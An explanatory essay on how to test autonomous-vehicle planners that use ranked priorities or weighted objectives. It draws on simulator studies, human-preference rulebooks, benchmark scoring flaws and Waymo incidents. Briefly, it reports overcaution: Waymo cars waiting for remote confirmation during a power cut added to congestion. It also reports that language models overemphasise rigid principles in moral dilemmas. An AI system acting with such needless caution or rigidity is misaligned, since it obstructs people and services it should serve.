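Only a driving test can measure how a rule affects collisions, delays and breaches of traffic law, since surveys just record which rules people like. A fair test would compare two planners that have the same sensors, predictions and possible movements, and differ only in how they rank those movements. Nobody seems to have published such a test from public roads, and the closest comparisons come from simulators.

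### Ordered objectives in a simulator

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to drive across junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Some agents learned from a single weighted reward. Others had five separate objectives, ranked in this order: safety (no collisions, no leaving the road), risk (such as keeping enough clearance), lane keeping, progress and comfort.

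Learned estimates, like computed risks, are almost never exactly equal, so under strict priority the car could stay stopped for a negligible gain in clearance. The ordered agents therefore treat nearly equal estimates as equal.

For each objective, a neural network estimates the full range of results an action might have, from unlucky to lucky. At each point in that range, the algorithm finds the best value that any action achieves. An action's score is the negative of its average distance from these best values, so a perfect score is zero. The algorithm discards every action that scores below another by more than a set tolerance, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective. The table shows invented scores for three actions that tie on safety.

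| Action | Risk | Lane keeping | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −0.05 | −0.10 | −1.40 |
| Drive on | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Cut the corner | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.05 |

With no tolerance, the car stands still, because −0.05 beats −0.15. With a tolerance of 0.2, cutting the corner is eliminated and the other two actions tie on risk and lane keeping, so the car drives on because driving on scores far better on progress. In effect, the tolerance is measured from the best action at each level, which avoids the circular choices that other tolerance bands can produce. Abouelazm and colleagues give the frozen car as their reason for having a tolerance, but they did not measure it, since they tested tolerances of 0.4 and 0.2 but not zero.

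The next table compares their preferred ordered agent, which had a tolerance of 0.2, with two agents trained on the weighted reward. They gave the larger one as many output branches as the ordered agent, to check that any gain did not come just from a bigger network.

| Traffic density | Agent | Success | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Weighted | 73.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | Weighted, larger | 70.4% | 27.2% | 2.3% |
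| 0.5 | Ordered | 81.6% | 17.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | Weighted | 51.3% | 47.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.75 | Weighted, larger | 53.2% | 45.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | Ordered | 67.9% | 31.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 | Weighted | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| 1.0 | Weighted, larger | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | Ordered | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |

The ordered agent did better at every density, and its lead grew as traffic got denser. But how the software compared actions, and what it counted as a tie, mattered at least as much as having priorities. One variant kept the same order of objectives but compared actions only by their worst outcomes, with a tolerance of 0.4. It succeeded in 22.4% of trips in the densest traffic, about half as often as the smaller weighted agent. The full method with the same tolerance succeeded in 45.5% of those trips, less often than the larger weighted agent.

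At all three traffic densities, a version that applied the priority order when choosing actions but not during training crashed less often than the agent chosen as best (33.5% against 35.3% in the densest traffic). But more of its trips ended without the car succeeding, crashing or leaving the road, presumably because it ran out of time. Someone who puts safety before progress might prefer that version, although the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

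The weighted agents used only one set of weights, taken from the same group's earlier work, so the experiment does not show that ordered objectives would outperform a better-tuned weighted sum. A car that crashes at a third of busy junctions is also far from ready for real roads.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, use priorities to train software from recorded data alone. The software first learns to keep safety costs low, and then learns to earn rewards such as progress. Since the second stage could undo the first, it includes a penalty on safety costs with an adjustable weight λ:

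new λ = max(0, λ + ν · (C − κ))

C is the current safety cost, κ is the permitted cost and ν sets the size of each adjustment. If κ is 10 and ν is 0.1, a cost of 14 raises the weight by 0.4, and a cost of 8 lowers it by 0.2. Yang and colleagues report fewer safety violations and better performance than competing methods on robotics and driving tasks. They describe the order as strict, but the method accepts any driving style that stays within the permitted cost, so it is a threshold rule enforced by a changing weight.

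### An exception for blocked lanes

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested an exception more directly in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They built 1,000 simulated scenes in which an object blocks the car's lane beside a solid line. German traffic rules allow the car to cross the line in this situation.

The car loses points for colliding, leaving its lane and leaving the road. In slightly simplified form, this part of the reward is

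r = c(1) · r(collision) + ρ · l · ( c(2) · r(lane) + r(road) )

Each r on the right is −1 if the car breaks that rule and 0 otherwise, l is the distance the car has just covered, and c(1) and c(2) are fixed weights. ρ is normally 1 but falls to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle, which reduces the penalty for crossing the line to a tenth of its usual size and leaves the penalty for a collision unchanged.

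Bogdoll and colleagues tested this reward with two kinds of learning software. Agents that controlled the steering and speed directly could not handle the scenes, and the new reward alone made no clear difference. Performance improved greatly when one of the agents chose whole trajectories instead. With the exception then added, the car got farther and finished in the right lane more often. It still failed in some scenes, mostly because it returned to its lane too early.

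The exception therefore seems to help a car that can already plan a path around an obstacle. But it works by changing a weight inside a sum, so the result does not show how a strict exception would perform. It is also broader than the legal exception, because it cuts the penalty for leaving the road to a tenth, even when the opposite lane is free. And the simulator signalled to the agent when there was an obstacle, which a real car would have to detect itself.

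### Which method predicts what people find reasonable?

People can also judge the driving. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), 65 experienced drivers watched pairs of videos in which a simulated car handled the same scene in two ways, and judged which was more reasonable. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes.

Helou and colleagues then tried to predict the preferred video from how badly each trajectory broke 14 driving rules. One method was a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the answers. Another was logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight and adds up the weighted violations, much like an aggregate objective. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and tested the regression on the rest.

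| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for pairs it left unranked | 78.4% |
| Weighted sum | 79.1% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Typical individual driver, compared with the group's verdict | 84.1% |

The difference between the rulebook and the weighted sum is well within the margin of error. That is a good result for the rulebook, which was written without any answers to learn from. The two methods made different mistakes, though. In one scene the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred the video in which it hits the vehicle. The weighted sum favored the video in which it hits the pedestrian. A rulebook whose top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians cannot make that mistake if the collision is detected.

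In another scene, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 people preferred the second option. The rulebook ranked the close pass as better because it places keeping to the correct side above clearance, however small the violation. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring any breach of a higher rule that is below some level, which would turn that rule into a threshold rule.

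The scenes were simple, with sunny weather and no traffic lights or cyclists, and other road users did not react to the car. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which matters a lot for a method that puts avoiding collisions first.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote a new rulebook with its rules in ranked groups, which predicted 80.9% of the same answers. The figure rose to 86.0% when they let the order of the groups vary by scene, keeping safety-critical rules on top. They chose those orders knowing the answers, so the higher figure shows how well a flexible rulebook can fit people's judgements, not how well it would predict new ones.

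One of these scenes shows why a single order of rules is inadequate. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard rulebook has the car swerve or change lanes to restore the clearance, but most people wanted it to keep its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest separating breaches caused by the car from those caused by others, as the at-fault rule does for collisions.

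### Language models as judges

One problem with fixed scores is that they miss context, and some researchers hope that models trained on language and images can supply it. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects scenes in which a standard rule-based score and human preference often differ, for instance because a careful driver lost points for making less progress. The human judgments came from a single annotator with over five years of research experience in the field, so a model that agrees with them matches one expert's preferences.

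*DriveJudge* (2026) removes pairs from that collection in which both trajectories are about equally good, since forcing people to choose between them adds noise. Its examples also show the limits of acceptable exceptions. Crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck counts as reasonable, but staying in the opposite lane too long or running a red light does not. A score that only recorded whether the car crossed the line would treat the brief crossing and the long stay in the opposite lane alike.

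In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto gave dilemmas from the Moral Machine to four language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to be less compromising than people. A 2025 study by Takemoto and Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad tested 52 models on the dilemmas and found that many overemphasized particular principles.

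A car that relied on such a model might therefore treat a mild public preference almost as a strict priority. The tests do not show that it would, because answering a written dilemma is very different from controlling a car, and newer models have replaced those tested in 2024. In the larger study, newer versions were not consistently closer to human judgements, so developers would have to repeat the test with every update.

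### How the measure can decide the winner

A comparison is of little use if its measure of success already favours one side. Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, simulate a car that can hit a rigid barrier ahead or steer into pedestrians. In one run the car starts at 20 metres per second, ten metres from both, and braking slows it only to about 17 before impact. They compare steering towards the lowest predicted injury cost with always staying on course, which they call the deontological approach. If the result is also measured in predicted injury cost, the first method can never do worse. The test is informative only if injuries are measured independently of the planner's estimates. Always staying on course also poorly represents exception rules, since few defenders of such rules would recommend it.

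Benchmarks can mix the two methods. According to *Mosaic* (2026), the nuPlan benchmark sets a planner's score for a scene to zero if it breaks a safety-critical rule, and otherwise takes a weighted average of things like progress and comfort. Safety comes first within a scene, but the final result is the average over all scenes, so slightly higher scores in other scenes can outweigh a crash. Suppose one planner scores 80 in 99 scenes and causes a crash in the hundredth, while another scores 79 in all of them. The planner that crashed ranks higher, by 79.2 to 79.

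Scoring planners on their similarity to human driving can also distort the result. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested a planner with widely separated weights for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency on 150 recorded scenes. The planner's compliance averaged 0.04 percentage points below the recorded human drivers' on 16 safety and traffic-law rules, but 10.1 points below on two rules that rewarded following the human's path. Averaging all 18 rules equally would have put the planner about 1.2 points behind, mostly because it chose a different path through the scene.

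Averages can also hide faults. The same planner scored 2.9 points worse on avoiding surfaces it should not drive on and 2.3 points worse on keeping to the speed limit, mainly in the hardest scenes. Hajieghrary and colleagues did not test a strict version of the planner, so their results do not show whether that version would have avoided these faults.

The choice of scenes matters as much as the measure. Chang and colleagues ran two driving programs through 200 common scenes and 27 based on collision reports, and had a search program vary speeds and distances to provoke failures. One driving program followed a given path using fixed rules, and the other had learned by reinforcement learning. The table shows their average rulebook violations on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher-priority rules counting more.

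| Scenes | Fixed rules | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Common, without pedestrians or cyclists | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, without pedestrians or cyclists | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The program with fixed rules was slightly better in common scenes and much worse in dangerous ones. Neither program used the rulebook to plan, so this result doesn't show whether priority rules improve driving. But testing only one kind of scene would have led a researcher to choose the worse program for the other.

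### What incidents on the road can show

Chang and colleagues describe two real incidents. A Waymo car swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen into the road in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to drive round a large puddle. Priority rules could explain both manoeuvres, if Waymo ranks avoiding collisions above lane keeping and Tesla ranks comfort above staying on the correct side. A weighted sum could also produce both, and the Tesla's software may have mistaken the puddle for an obstacle. An investigator would need the planner's records, or many similar scenes with a smaller puddle or an oncoming lorry, to tell these explanations apart.

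American states generally have a very clear rule that drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus while children were getting off. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some of them after Waymo had changed the software. Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

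These cases do not show that Waymo's cars weighed a child's safety against a few seconds' delay. The software may have failed to recognise the signals, or it may have had a rule that stopped applying too early. A strict ban on passing school buses would also fail if the car did not notice the stop arm. The cases do show that clear rules help outsiders detect faults. A school district could count the breaches from its buses' own cameras, without access to the planner, and raise the alarm before any child was hurt, when nobody could have found the fault from injury figures alone.

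During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo cars were too cautious and added to the congestion while they waited for answers from remote staff. They could already treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. Cars stopped in the street can also delay ambulances, and in 2023 the city's fire department complained that driverless taxis were getting in its crews' way. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which amounts to an exception to the precaution of asking first.

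A single objective could have caused the same jam if it had penalized a wrong turn at a dark junction too heavily or left out the delay to everyone behind. The case does show that designers have to test a rule on a whole fleet, since the harm it does may depend on how many cars follow it at once.

### A test for a proposed exception

Designers who want to add an exception to a planner should first write it as an inequality that a computer can check. For the van case, it might be

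reject T if p(T) − p(safest) > 0.1 percentage points

Here p(T) is the predicted chance that trajectory T seriously injures someone, and p(safest) is the lowest such chance of any available trajectory. Swerving adds 0.9 points, so the planner rejects it. If no trajectory breaks the limit, the planner uses its ordinary total.

Tests should compare a planner that has an exception rule with the same planner without the rule. Both versions need the same predictions, candidate trajectories and amount of tuning. Testing several weights for injury would be better than testing one, so that the exception rule doesn't perform better merely because the single score was badly weighted.

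In many scenes, the two versions will choose differently only at certain stakes. Suppose the total values a serious injury at 3 million euros. The table shows what happens when the riskier trajectory avoids the damage in the first column but adds the chance of injury in the top row.

| Damage avoided | 0.05% added risk | 0.5% added risk | 5% added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | both refuse the risk | both refuse the risk | both refuse the risk |
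| 30,000 euros | both accept the risk | **they differ** | both refuse the risk |
| 1 million euros | both accept the risk | **they differ** | **they differ** |

Only three of the nine combinations test the exception. Designers should therefore vary the damage and the risk separately, and concentrate on the combinations where the versions act differently. They should also include ordinary traffic, because an exception that works in emergencies may make the car hesitate everywhere else.

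People who did not tune the planner should choose the scenes and keep them hidden until the test. Chang and colleagues offer a practical way to cover many situations. They describe each scene by a list of features, such as who is turning and who is ahead, and repeatedly add the scene least like those already chosen. With 100 scenes, each of the 3,232 possible combinations of features differed from some chosen scene in at most two of seven features. Testers can then search for failures by varying the speeds and distances within each scene.

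The test should also include wrong risk estimates. If the true added risk is 0.15 points and the planner's estimate is half of that, the exception does not apply and the car may take the risk. Running each scene with the predicted risks halved and doubled would show how much protection the exception still provides when the estimates are wrong.

The results should list serious injuries, property damage, delay and traffic violations separately, along with who was affected by each. Combining them into one figure would require the disputed weights. If people also judge the driving, they should see the same information the planner used. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), for example, showed 21 people the same simplified overhead view that its ranking software used.

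Showing that serious injuries are rare takes many runs. If a car completes n independent runs without a serious injury, its true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, designers would need about 3,000 injury-free runs of that kind of scene, and they would need more if even one run caused a serious injury.

Before the first run, the designers should publish what would count as failure. They might agree to drop the exception if it does not reduce serious injuries to people outside the car by at least a fifth, if it increases injuries to passengers at all, or if it delays the average trip by more than 20 seconds. These limits make sense if supporters defend the exception by its results. If they defend it as a matter of rights, a rise in total injuries would not refute it, so they should state beforehand how many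 extra injuries they would accept to keep it.
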